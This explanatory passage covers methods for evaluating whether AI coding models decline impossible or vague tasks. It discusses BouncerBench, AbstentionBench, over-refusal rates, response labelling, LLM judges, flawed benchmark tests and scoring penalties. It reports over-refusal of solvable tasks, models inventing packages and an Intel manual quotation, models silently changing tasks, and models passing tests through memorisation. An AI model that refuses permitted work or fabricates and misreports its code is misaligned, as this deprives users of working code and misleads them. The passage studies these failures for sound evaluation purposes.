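BouncerBench tests both reasons for declining, a defective task and a probably wrong answer. In one test, a model reads a bug report and decides whether to reject it as too vague. Experienced developers had already rated 1,699 reports for OpenAI, with three developers per report, on a scale from 0 (clear) to 3 (almost impossible to understand). BouncerBench counts a report as one to reject if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3, which makes 650 reports, or 38%. In the other test, a model reads a patch for a bug report and decides whether to reject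 it as wrong. Other AI systems wrote the patches, so the models don't judge their own work. Of the 642 patches, 405 (63%) are wrong.

| Model | Vague reports rejected | Clear reports rejected | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 0.6% | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.9% | 2.0% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| o4-mini | 26.8% | 5.4% | 46.2% | 13.1% |
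| Codex (o4-mini with access to the project's code) | 21.5% | 4.0% | 61.0% | 16.9% |

For each test, the left-hand column shows recall and the right-hand column shows the over-refusal rate. These models date from early 2025, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the models that caught the most bad inputs also rejected the most good ones, a tradeoff almost absent from Dasu and colleagues' results. Judging a real bug report or patch is less clear-cut than judging an easy control.

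Mathews and Nagappan wanted a main score that a model couldn't raise by always rejecting. They calculate an F-measure, which combines precision and recall, once for rejecting and once for accepting, and take the average. This only partly works, because a model that rejected all 642 patches would still score 0.39, higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.35) and GPT-4.1 (0.36). Readers could easily spot such a model from the two rates in the table, which would both be 100%.

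The study also combined the two filters, with o4-mini screening the reports and Codex screening the patches. Of the 642 patches, 333 got through, 191 correct and 142 wrong. The share of wrong patches among those a developer would see fell from 63% to 43%. Coverage fell from 100% to 52%, and the pass rate fell from 37% to 30% because the filters also removed 46 correct patches. *Abstain and Validate* (2025) studies a similar pair of filters for program repair in an industrial setting and calls BouncerBench's analysis complementary.

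"Too vague" is a less certain label than "impossible". For six of the supposedly vague reports, Mathews and Nagappan found that every patch AI systems had submitted was correct, and they left those reports out of the patch test. The vague and clear reports also describe different bugs and differ in length, so a model could partly succeed by reacting to those differences. A better test would pair each clear report with a copy that lacks a crucial detail.

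### Removing something the solution needs

Deletion is how several other benchmarks make their impossible tasks. It works well when the model may use only what the evaluator supplies.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Answerability of Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, studied coding assistants that look up a library's documentation before writing code. They started with requests paired with the right documentation pages, then replaced those pages with similar but useless ones. To keep models from relying on memory, they used libraries that were obscure, private or rewritten with new names. Their benchmark, RaCGEval, has 283 answerable requests, 492 unanswerable ones and 241 that are partly answerable, for instance because they combine an answerable request with an unanswerable one. Programmers checked the labels because some replacement pages turned out to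 be useful.

The models had to sort the requests into these three groups. Without worked examples in the prompt, the best model, a version of Google's Gemma trained for the task, got 46.7% right. Labeling every request unanswerable would have got 48% right, since that is the share of unanswerable requests in the benchmark. An accuracy figure for a mixed set of tasks means little without the score of a constant answer for comparison.

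*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents, models that act by calling tools such as a payment service, stop when a tool they need is missing. Most of the tasks aren't programming tasks. Cheng and colleagues had three models complete solvable tasks, then removed the tools that every successful attempt had used. Two annotators checked 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and confirmed that just under 95% of those were impossible. GPT-5.5 did best of the nine models in the main comparison, but it still carried on with 23.5% of the impossible tasks.

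GPT-5.5 and another OpenAI model, gpt-oss 120B, carried on least often. They also completed the fewest of the original, solvable tasks, about 50% compared with 57% to 60% for the other models. They may have been worse at the tasks or given up on some they could have done. An over-refusal rate can distinguish between these explanations, unlike a success rate.

### AbstentionBench

The counterpart outside code is *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 question-answering datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some of the questions have false premises, some depend on opinion and others lack necessary information. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made three of the datasets by cutting mathematics and science questions down to their final sentence, and kept the originals as controls. They also rejected one existing dataset because many of its supposedly unanswerable questions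 had answers.

Across 20 models, average recall ranged from 43% to 71% and was only weakly related to accuracy on the answerable questions. A version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training in step-by-step reasoning had the highest accuracy, 81%, but a recall of only 46%. The ordinary version had an accuracy of 78% and a recall of 66%. Size made almost no difference within the Llama 3.1 family, where recall was 66% at 8B, 64% at 70B and 68% at 405B.

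All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and the finding about size doesn't hold generally. In Cheng and colleagues' study, larger Qwen3.5 models were better at stopping when a tool was missing, but the largest Llama 3.1 model was worse than the 70B one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training choices within each family matter more than size. Given this and the split between theory and package names in Dasu and colleagues' results, it is unsafe to assume that the next, bigger model will be better at declining.

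Kirichenko and colleagues use recall as their main metric because precision was close to 100% on most of the datasets. That was reasonable for the models they tested, but it would not be if developers began training models to score well on the benchmark, since the easiest way to raise recall is to decline more tasks of every kind.

### How the task mix changes precision

Recall and over-refusal each depend on one kind of task, so adding more tasks of the other kind doesn't change them. Precision does change. If m is the share of tasks that are impossible, r is the recall and f is the over-refusal rate, then

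precision = r × m ÷ (r × m + f × (1 − m))

The table applies this to a model with a recall of 60% and an over-refusal rate of 5%, on benchmarks of 10,000 tasks.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | Impossible tasks declined | Solvable tasks declined | Abstention precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4,500 | 125 | 97% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 250 | 92% |
| 25% | 1,500 | 375 | 80% |
| 5% | 300 | 475 | 39% |
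| 1% | 60 | 495 | 11% |

The model behaves identically in every row. Nearly all its refusals are justified when 75% of the tasks are impossible, about the share in Dasu and colleagues' benchmark, but most are wrong when only 5% are. Dasu and colleagues chose a share that gave them plenty of impossible requests to analyse, and it isn't an estimate of how often developers make such requests.

In BouncerBench, o4-mini's precision in rejecting vague bug reports also falls when fewer of the reports are vague. On the full set, where 38% are vague, its rates imply a precision of about 75%. On the 642 reports that match the patches, where 16% are vague, it rejected 20 vague reports and 22 clear ones, a precision of 48%. If its recall and over-refusal rate were the same as on the full set, its precision on these reports would be 49%, so the smaller share of vague reports accounts for essentially the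 whole drop.

When impossible tasks are rare, precision depends heavily on the over-refusal rate, and measuring that rate takes many solvable tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B refused 60% of Dasu and colleagues' 270 impossible requests and none of the 91 solvable controls. But a model that declined 3% of solvable tasks would have about a 6% chance of declining none of 91. If 5% of requests were impossible, precision would be 100% with no over-refusal and 51% with 3% over-refusal. A benchmark meant to predict behaviour in ordinary use therefore needs far more controls than impossible tasks.

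### Which results to pool

Evaluators should compute the pass rate, coverage and the three hallucination rates on solvable tasks only. Otherwise, on a benchmark with 75% impossible tasks, a perfect model would have a pass rate of 25%, and its abstention rate of 75% would look like extreme caution. On solvable tasks, the over-refusal rate is the abstention rate, A/N. For impossible tasks, evaluators should report both recall and the rate of ungrounded code, because a response can be neither a refusal nor a hallucination, as the misspelled package shows.

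Results for theoretical impossibilities, invented software and vague requests should also be reported separately. Dasu and colleagues' 54% is an average over the questions they chose. It would have been 94% if they had asked only about npm packages, and 5% with only variants of textbook problems. Easy controls should be reported separately from difficult solvable tasks, because declining an easy control is nearly always a mistake, while declining a difficult task is often reasonable.

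Within one of these groups, an evaluator can pool results across programming languages and phrasings, as long as every model is tested on the same tasks. Precision always combines results from impossible and solvable tasks, so evaluators should report the proportion of each alongside it. They should also report recall and the over-refusal rate, so that readers can recalculate precision for their own mix of tasks.

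Rates from different benchmarks shouldn't be averaged together. AbstentionBench counts an answer with sufficient caveats as an abstention, while Dasu and colleagues count code that follows a warning as a hallucination, so the same behaviour raises recall in one study and lowers it in the other.

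## Labelling each response as correct, wrong or declined

Whether a failed response is labelled wrong or declined doesn't affect the pass rate, but it changes every other rate. In the earlier example, Model B had 110 correct, 40 wrong and 50 declined responses. If a second evaluator reviewed the same responses and labelled 10 borderline declined ones as wrong, the counts would become 110, 50 and 40. Coverage would rise from 75% to 80%, the overall error rate from 20% to 25%, the selective error rate from 27% to 31%, and the guess rate on misses from 44% to 56%.

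### A procedure for borderline responses

On solvable tasks, an evaluator can settle most cases by asking four questions in order.

1. Did a time or token limit cut the response off before it contained an answer? If so, count it as wrong and also add it to a separate tally of missing answers.
2. Does the response offer a program or patch as a solution? If so, run the tests, whatever warnings come with it. A pass is correct and a failure is wrong.
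3. If there is no solution, does the model make clear that it isn't offering one, or ask for information? If so, it declined.
4. Is there neither a solution nor an explanation? Count the response as wrong and add it to the tally of missing answers.

| Response | Case for "declined" | Case against | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | The user gets no faulty code | The task stays unsolved, but the pass rate already reflects that | Declined |
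| Clarifying question without code | The user gets no faulty code and can reply | The model may be able to solve the task after a reply | Declined, with its own tally |
| Empty patch | The project stays as it was | The model may claim to have fixed the bug | Declined if the model admits it has no fix, otherwise wrong |
| Stub or `NotImplementedError` | The program stops instead of returning a bad result | The user gets something that looks like a program | Declined if the whole answer is an explicit stub, otherwise run the tests |
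| Warning followed by code | The user knows about the doubt | The user may run the code anyway | Run the tests |
| Silently changed task | The model didn't attempt the actual task | The user can't tell | Wrong |
| Timeout | The user gets no code | The model didn't choose to stop | Wrong, with its own tally |
| Token budget spent without an answer | The user gets no code | A larger budget often produces an answer | Wrong, with its own tally |

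For most of these responses, the choice is between wrong and declined, so it affects the rates in the same way as for the ten borderline tasks above. But when the model gives a warning followed by code, or silently changes the task, the choice can also change the pass rate.

A model given the bill-splitting task might ask who should pay the extra cent. The question is harmless but unnecessary, because any choice satisfies the description. If the benchmark can simulate a user, the evaluator should reply and label the final response. Otherwise "declined" is the better label, and a separate count shows how often the model asked a question instead of giving up.

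If a benchmark accepts only code, a stub may be a model's only way to decline. A function whose whole body raises `NotImplementedError` should count as declined, because it stops the program when called. A function containing only `pass` should count as an answer, and it will fail the tests. In Python it returns `None` without an error, so the fault may surface somewhere else. A long program with one unfinished function should also count as an answer.

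The label for a warning followed by code matters more, because such responses make up 19% of what Dasu and colleagues counted as hallucinations. Counting them as refusals instead would change the study's main result from 54% hallucinations and 31% refusals to about 44% and 41%. The change would also favour the better models. In the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, 29% of hallucinations came with a warning, compared with 4% in the two oldest models. Relabelling would cut the average hallucination rate from about 26% to 19% for the best three, but only from 87% to about 84% for the oldest two.

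On a solvable task, code that comes after a warning may well pass the tests. If an evaluator labelled ten such passes from Model B as declined, its pass rate would fall from 55% to 50%, even though users would still receive those ten working programs. However, if a coding tool hides the code whenever the model expresses doubt, a safeguard that Dasu and colleagues suggest, the user sees only a refusal, so the evaluator should label the response as declined.

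A model silently changes a task when it drops a constraint or returns a memorised solution to a similar problem. Such changes account for 13% of the hallucinations in the same study. Tests detect the change only if they check the part that changed. Otherwise the evaluator records a pass, so ten such responses would add five points to Model B's pass rate and lower its selective error rate. But if a model openly explains that a requested package doesn't exist and uses a real one instead, Dasu and colleagues count the response as a refusal.

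How to label a timeout depends on its cause. If a submitted program runs too slowly for the tests, the answer is wrong. If an agent runs out of time after changing some files, the evaluator should test the files as they stand. If the evaluator's own server fails, the evaluator should leave that run unlabelled and run the task again.

"Wrong" is the safer default label for a response cut off by a limit, although strictly the response is neither a wrong answer nor a decision to decline. It needs one of the three labels because C, W and A must add up to N, and labelling it "declined" would let a model lower its error rates by running out of time. Readers who disagree can use the separate tally to move these responses.

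How to label missing answers is unsettled. Dasu and colleagues limited each response to 16,384 tokens (pieces of words), including the model's reasoning. MiniMax-M3 reached that limit on 28 prompts, so they re-ran those with a limit of 131,072 tokens. It finished 23 of them, but reached the higher limit on the other five and still gave no answer. When they re-ran a sister model, MiniMax-M2.7, on nine prompts where it had given no answer, six of the responses were refusals. They label missing answers as hallucinations because the user receives nothing useful, which adds about five points to MiniMax-M3's hallucination rate. But an empty response contains nothing ungrounded, so a separate category would be clearer.

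### Replies that decline without saying so

An evaluator can detect abstentions by searching for phrases such as "I don't know" or by having a language model classify each reply. These methods can give very different results. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used both on short factual questions while studying whether models follow a stated scoring rule. For RL-Zero General, an open reasoning model, the classifying model counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while the phrase search, which checked only the first sentence of each reply, counted 1%.

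The gap is large enough to change a conclusion. Suppose a model answers 100 of 200 questions correctly. With 20% abstentions, it has 60 wrong answers and a selective error rate of 37.5%. With 1% abstentions, it has 98 wrong answers and a rate of 49%.

The higher count is probably closer to the truth. Moon compared both methods with human labels on 240 randomly chosen replies from the study's main set of models. The language model matched the human labels on 97% of these replies, and the phrase search matched them on 84%. On another 60 replies where the two methods disagreed, the language model matched the human labels 87% of the time and the phrase search 10%. Three of the four model families in the main set almost never stated an abstention in the first sentence, so the phrase search found almost no abstentions from them.

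Part of the labelling is easier for code because a script can check whether a response contains a program. But a search for refusal phrases would still mislabel as declined a response that begins "this may be impossible" and then supplies the code. Moon recommends that evaluators state how they identify abstentions and repeat important comparisons with a second, validated method.

### Telling ungrounded code from a bug

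An evaluator may also want to know whether the code in a wrong response is ungrounded. Dasu and colleagues propose asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it relies on. If a sorting function stops one element too early, the debugger can correct the boundary and keep the algorithm, so the fault is an ordinary bug. If the code imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, a module that doesn't exist, the programmer has to replace the module, so the code is ungrounded.

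The test is less clear when the code uses a real function for the wrong purpose. Dasu and colleagues call this a bug if the function could meet some reading of the requirement, and a hallucination if the model's output contains a false claim about what the function does.

Ungrounded code can also pass every test. Here is an invented Python response to the earlier request, which asked for an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory.

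```python
def count_distinct(stream):
    """Exact count in constant memory."""
    seen = set()
    for item in stream:
        seen.add(item)
    return len(seen)
```

The function returns the right number for every input, but the description in the second line is false because the set grows with each new item. Debugging can't make it true, since exact counting needs memory that grows with the number of items. A test suite compares the function's result with the expected one. It doesn't check comments, and it measures memory only if someone wrote a test for that.

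Dasu and colleagues sorted hallucinations by the earliest stage at which a programmer's tools would catch them. About 2% wouldn't parse, and 47% would parse but try to install, import or call something that doesn't exist. The 43% mentioned earlier could compile and run, so they would pass both checks, and the remaining 8% contained no code. When requests involved theoretical impossibilities, 80% of the hallucinations could run, compared with 18% when they involved invented software.

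In one case where the code could run, gpt-oss 120B made up a quotation from an Intel manual guaranteeing that a processor core can write 64 bytes in one indivisible step. The model then built a data structure that relied on this guarantee. Tests might pass thousands of times before accesses from two cores happened to collide.

Checking package names against a registry would therefore catch many inventions, but far from all. Even among the hallucinations about invented software, nearly a fifth were ordinary working code with the fictional name attached. To find these, a person or another model has to read what the response claims about the code.

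### Checking an automated judge against people

Evaluators are unlikely to read thousands of responses by hand, so they use a language model as the judge and compare a sample of its labels with human ones. Dasu and colleagues sampled 138 responses from different models and types of request. One of the researchers labelled them without seeing the judge's labels, then reviewed and settled every disagreement.

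| Human label | Judge: hallucination | Judge: refusal | Judge: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Correct | 5 | 0 | 47 |

The judge agreed with the human label on 130 of the 138 responses, or 94%. Some agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if the judge assigned its labels at random, using each as often as it did. Here it is 33%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.91. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

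The table is more informative than either number because it shows how many mistakes the judge made in each direction. The judge found 42 of the 45 human-labelled hallucinations and wrongly added five others. These errors nearly cancel out, so it reported 47 hallucinations where the human found 45, but they may not cancel out in every part of the benchmark. Most of the disagreements came from solvable controls in which a model used a real package but invented one of its functions. Only 5% of control responses were hallucinations, so mislabelling a few percent of those responses could change that rate a lot.

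The check also covered only 138 responses, so the 95% confidence interval for the agreement runs from about 89% to 97%. That is about eight responses per model, too few to show whether the judge treats all 17 models alike. Rechecking only the disagreements can also raise the measured agreement, because the human may change a label to match the judge's but never rechecks cases where both gave the same wrong label. A second human labeller would help with this problem.

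Agreement also depends on how detailed the labels are. Of the 42 responses that both the judge and the human called hallucinations, they agreed on the type of behaviour, such as a confident invention or a warning followed by code, for only 67%. The 19% share for warnings, and the adjusted results based on it, are therefore rough. The judge and the human agreed on whether the code could run for 29 of 30 responses.

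The judge was given a note explaining why each request was impossible, and it often labelled empty responses as refusals. This mistake was systematic, so better sampling wouldn't have fixed it. Dasu and colleagues now label empty responses with a fixed rule before they reach the judge. Evaluators should do the same with anything a script can decide reliably, such as whether a response is empty or a limit cut it off.

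### Errors in the tests

Tests also mislabel some programs. Weak tests pass wrong programs, which lowers the measured selective error rate, and faulty tests fail correct ones, which raises it. Neither error affects coverage, because declined tasks have no program to test.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* introduced EvalPlus, an early tool for strengthening weak test suites. EvalPlus generates new test inputs with a language model and by altering existing inputs. It expanded HumanEval's tests 81-fold, according to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023). A reduced version with 47 times fewer tests caught wrong programs about as well, so the choice of tests matters more than their number.

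FuzzEval, a newer method from Jeong and colleagues, creates tests by fuzzing. Security researchers developed this technique to find bugs by feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs. Jeong and colleagues run the fuzzer on a reference solution and record the output for each input. Each input and its recorded output then become a test for the generated program. The current version of their paper, *Towards Functional Correctness of Large Code Models with Selective Generation*, applies this to four existing benchmarks, with at least 600 tests per problem. The method needs a correct reference solution, and someone has to adapt each problem so that the fuzzer can run it.

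FuzzEval's default standard for correctness is lenient. Jeong and colleagues count a program as correct if they can be 95% confident that it gives the right output on at least 65% of inputs. A program that passes 15 tests out of 20 counts as wrong because there is too little evidence, but one that passes 75 out of 100 counts as correct. Additional tests can therefore lower the measured error rate, whereas with EvalPlus they raised it. The lenient standard made little difference on APPS, a set of programming problems, where GPT-4o's error rate was 43.1% by this standard and 43.6% by pass@1. But it could hide rare failures, so an evaluator who needs programs to work every time should require them to pass every test.

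OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that experts had already screened. The company chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one task is to fix a diagram tool, but its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the task description, so a patch that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

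The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked 138 tasks that were difficult for o3. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed.

Models can still pass some of these tasks by reproducing the published fix from their training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. One needed an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't require, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had information about the parameter from the software's release notes. On such a task, a "correct" label may reflect memorization, and a model that fixed the bug as described would be labelled "wrong".

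OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the tests are faulty, and others are weak. Engineers judged tests that check too little to be the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, while a review by AI agents, with a human making the final decision, put the figure at 4.1%.

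To work out the effect on the selective error rate, let e be the true rate, a the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, and b the share of correct programs that fail them. Then

measured selective error rate = e × (1 − a) + (1 − e) × b

Datacurve, which publishes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, has estimated a and b for SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company had ten model configurations attempt 30 random tasks from each benchmark three times, and used a language model to judge whether the patches worked. Datacurve has an interest in the result, and its judge can make mistakes too, but the figures are useful as an example. The table applies them, along with figures for two invented test suites, to Models B and C from earlier.

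| Test suite | Wrong programs passed (a) | Correct programs failed (b) | Model B, true rate 27% | Model C, true rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (invented) | 25% | 0% | 20% | 4% |
| Faulty (invented) | 0% | 10% | 34% | 14.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% | 42% | 27% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% | 27% | 6% |

Faulty tests lower the measured reliability of a careful model the most, because most of its answers are correct and any of them can fail. With SWE-Bench Pro's estimated rates, even a model that never made a mistake would have a measured selective error rate of 24%. Faulty tests also reward declining, because a correct patch that fails one raises the selective error rate, while a refusal leaves it unchanged.

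An evaluator who knows a and b can reverse the calculation:

e = (measured rate − b) ÷ (1 − a − b)

For Model B on SWE-Bench Pro, that gives (0.42 − 0.24)/0.675, or 27% again. The correction assumes that a and b are the same for the tasks each model answers as for the audited tasks. That is doubtful for a model that answers only easy tasks, since the flawed tests may be concentrated among the hard tasks. Repairing or removing the broken tasks for every model is safer.

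### Invented packages per mention and per response

Package names are the easiest kind of ungrounded code to label, because a script can look them up. Even so, the choice of denominator and the treatment of refusals can reverse a ranking. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave each of five models nearly 40,000 Python and JavaScript questions, half from Stack Overflow and half written by language models. Unlike the requests in *Refusing the Impossible*, these were ordinary questions that named no invented packages.

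Churilov reports the share of all package mentions that were invented and the share of all responses with at least one invented package. The last column below excludes refusals and is calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Refusals | Invented, per mention | Invented, per response | Invented, per response that isn't a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
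| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest hallucination rate per mention and the lowest per response. A refusal mentions no packages, so it doesn't affect the rate per mention, but it adds a harmless response to the denominator of the rate per response. The selective and overall error rates differ in the same way. With refusals left out, GPT-5.4-mini ranks third per response. Its lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 per response and its gaps to Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 per mention could be due to chance.

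The refusal rates are uncertain. Churilov counts empty responses as refusals, while Dasu and colleagues count a response that ran out of tokens as a hallucination. GPT-5.4-mini also ran at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, which may have affected how often it gave no usable code. If the questions it refused were the most likely to lead to an invented package, refusing them also lowered its hallucination rate per mention.

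Looking up package names can also produce wrong labels. Some Python packages are installed under one name and imported under another, and earlier versions of the study counted the import names as invented even when the code was correct. They also relied on an outdated list of packages. For the current version, Churilov checked each name against the live registries using two methods, then repeated the checks at least 12 hours later. These and smaller corrections cut every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 removed were correct uses of real packages.

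Churilov labels a package name according to whether the package existed when the model wrote it, because someone may register an invented name later. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that the models had invented, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. A later lookup would have counted all 25 as real.

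## Setting the cost of a wrong answer and computing one score

Once every response has a label, an evaluator who wants to rank models by a single score has to decide how many correct programs make up for a wrong one. That number depends on where the programs will run and who checks them beforehand, so the evaluator can't get it from the benchmark.

### From an error penalty to a confidence threshold

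The simplest scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining, and takes away L points for a wrong answer. L is the error penalty. If an answer has probability q of being correct, it earns on average

q − L × (1 − q)

Declining earns 0, so answering pays only if this is positive, which means

q > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess that might be right raises the expected score, as under pass/fail grading. The penalty for a given threshold is L = t/(1 − t).

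An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then scores q on average and declining scores t, so answering again raises the expected score only if q is above t. Kalai and colleagues show that the two rules differ only in scale. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns 1, t and 0 into 1, 0 and −L. With t at 0.75, 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. Every model's total changes in the same way, so the ranking is unaffected.

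### The best model depends on the penalty

A model's average score per task is

score = (C − L × W)/N

which is the pass rate minus L times the overall error rate. The table gives this score, in points per 100 tasks, for the three invented models from earlier. On 200 tasks, Model A had 120 correct and 80 wrong answers, Model B had 110 and 40, and Model C had 19 and 1.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Model A | Model B | Model C | Declining everything |
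|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 55 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 35 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | −5 | 8 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | −125 | 5 | 0 |
| 99 | 99% | −3,900 | −1,925 | −40 | 0 |

Model A scores highest at thresholds below 20%, Model B from 20% to 70%, and Model C from 70% to 95%. Above 95%, declining every task scores higher than using any of the three models.

Each crossover point is the accuracy of the extra answers that one model gives and another doesn't. Model A gives 50 more answers than Model B, and 10 of them are correct, so Model A scores higher only if the threshold is below 20%. Model B gives 130 more answers than Model C, and 91 of them are correct, so Model B scores higher than Model C only if the threshold is below 70%. A model scores better than declining everything, which scores zero, only if its selective accuracy is above the threshold. Model C therefore falls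 below zero at 95%, Model B at 73% and Model A at 60%.

The same calculation works for the two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. For every 100 questions, o4-mini gave 4.6 more correct answers than GPT-5-mini and 56 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the threshold is below about 8%. GPT-5-mini's selective accuracy was 43%, so at any threshold above 43%, a script that always printed "I don't know" would outscore both models.

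Whether a safeguard seems worthwhile can also depend on the penalty. Kalai and colleagues made each of four models decline any SimpleQA question on which its two answers disagreed. This lowered all four models' accuracy but raised their scores when the penalty was 1. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52, GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28, Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.21 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.07 to 0.14.

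A single score therefore depends on a choice of penalty for wrong answers that it doesn't show. Any penalty above zero fits the ranking most people would agree on, in which a correct answer is better than none and none is better than a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models give only this ranking. An evaluator should publish the score at several penalties, such as the 0, 1, 3 and 9 that Kalai and colleagues used, so that readers can use the one that best fits their situation.

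The scores should appear next to zero, the score a model would get by declining everything, because even the top-ranked model may do more harm than good. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four of those models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the prompts stated the scoring rule.

### The threshold behind each published score

Researchers developed the main single scores on factual questions, questions about images, and mathematics and medical problems. None comes from code generation, but all except the last need only the three counts.

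| Score | Answering pays above | Best in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0% | Model A |
| F-score | Half the model's own F-score | Model B |
| Net score and Omniscience Index | 50% | Model B |
| Effective reliability, cost 10 | 91% | Model C |
| Effective reliability, cost 100 | 99% | Declining everything |
| Behavioral Alignment Score | Averages over all thresholds | Needs a stated confidence for each answer |

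The net score, which Artificial Analysis publishes as the Omniscience Index, sets L at 1. It ranges from −100 to 100, and partly correct answers score zero, the same as declining.

The net score is easy to understand, but very different models can get the same score. A model that solved 40 of the 200 tasks and declined the other 160 would score 20, the same as Model A. A score of zero could mean that a model declined everything or that half its answers were wrong. When Jackson and colleagues launched the index, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. The leading models now score far higher. The penalty of 1 is still a convention, and it is too low for code that nobody will check and too high where tests catch every error.

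### The F-score and its loophole

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA and summarised its results with an F-score. This is the harmonic mean of the pass rate and selective accuracy, an average that stays low if either number is low. It simplifies to

F = 2C/(2C + 2W + A)

Models A, B and C have F-scores of 60%, 63% and 17%. The score is still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model, applies it to a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions and says the score makes abstention "neither free nor fatal".

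Wei and colleagues point out a loophole, which they credit to Adam Kalai: a guess raises the expected F-score whenever it is more than 50% likely to be correct. In fact, the formula rewards much worse guesses. If a model answers one more question instead of declining it, the denominator grows by 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, while the numerator grows by 2 if it is right. On average, the score rises if

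q > C/(2C + 2W + A)

which is half the model's current F-score. A model with an F-score of 60% gains from any guess with more than a 30% chance of being correct, and a model with an F-score of 8% gains from any guess above 4%. So the F-score has no fixed cost of error, and it encourages the weakest models to guess the most.

In the SimpleQA results, Claude 3 Haiku answered 5.1% of the questions correctly and 19.6% wrongly, while GPT-4o-mini answered 8.6% correctly and 90.5% wrongly. Their F-scores were nearly equal, at 8.2% and 8.6%, although GPT-4o-mini gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Their net scores would be −14.5 and −81.9.

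The F-score also can't show that a model is worse than no model, because declining every question scores zero and a single correct answer scores higher. All eight models that Wei and colleagues tested would have net scores below zero. Wei and colleagues suggest closing the loophole with a fixed penalty for wrong answers, and Jackson and colleagues built the Omniscience Index on that suggestion.

### Effective reliability

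Visual question answering models answer questions about images, sometimes for people with visual impairments, who often can't check the answers themselves. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed effective reliability, a score with a penalty, c, that the evaluator can set. Correct answers earn up to 1 point, depending on how many human annotators gave the same answer. Declining earns 0, and an answer that matches none of the annotators' answers loses c points. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, c is the error penalty L.

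If a model declined exactly the questions it would get wrong, its effective reliability would equal its accuracy when it had to answer every question, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. This is an upper limit to compare with the model's actual score. For CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four models tested, the limit was 70%.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Never declining | Declining with the best method tested | Questions answered with that method |
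|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 55 | 79% |
| 10 | −153 | 26 | 40% |
| 100 | −2,163 | 8 | 11% |

The difference between 70 and 8 is how much the model loses, when the penalty for a wrong answer is high, because it can't reliably tell which of its answers are wrong. On a code benchmark, the upper limit would come from a run in which the model has to answer every problem.

Whitehead and colleagues chose the confidence cut-off separately for each cost, using questions set aside for tuning. Each of the three scores therefore reflects a different cut-off, and a product that always uses one cut-off could do much worse at the other two costs. Their partial credit suits questions on which people disagree, but it needs care with code, because a program that passes only some of its tests is still faulty.

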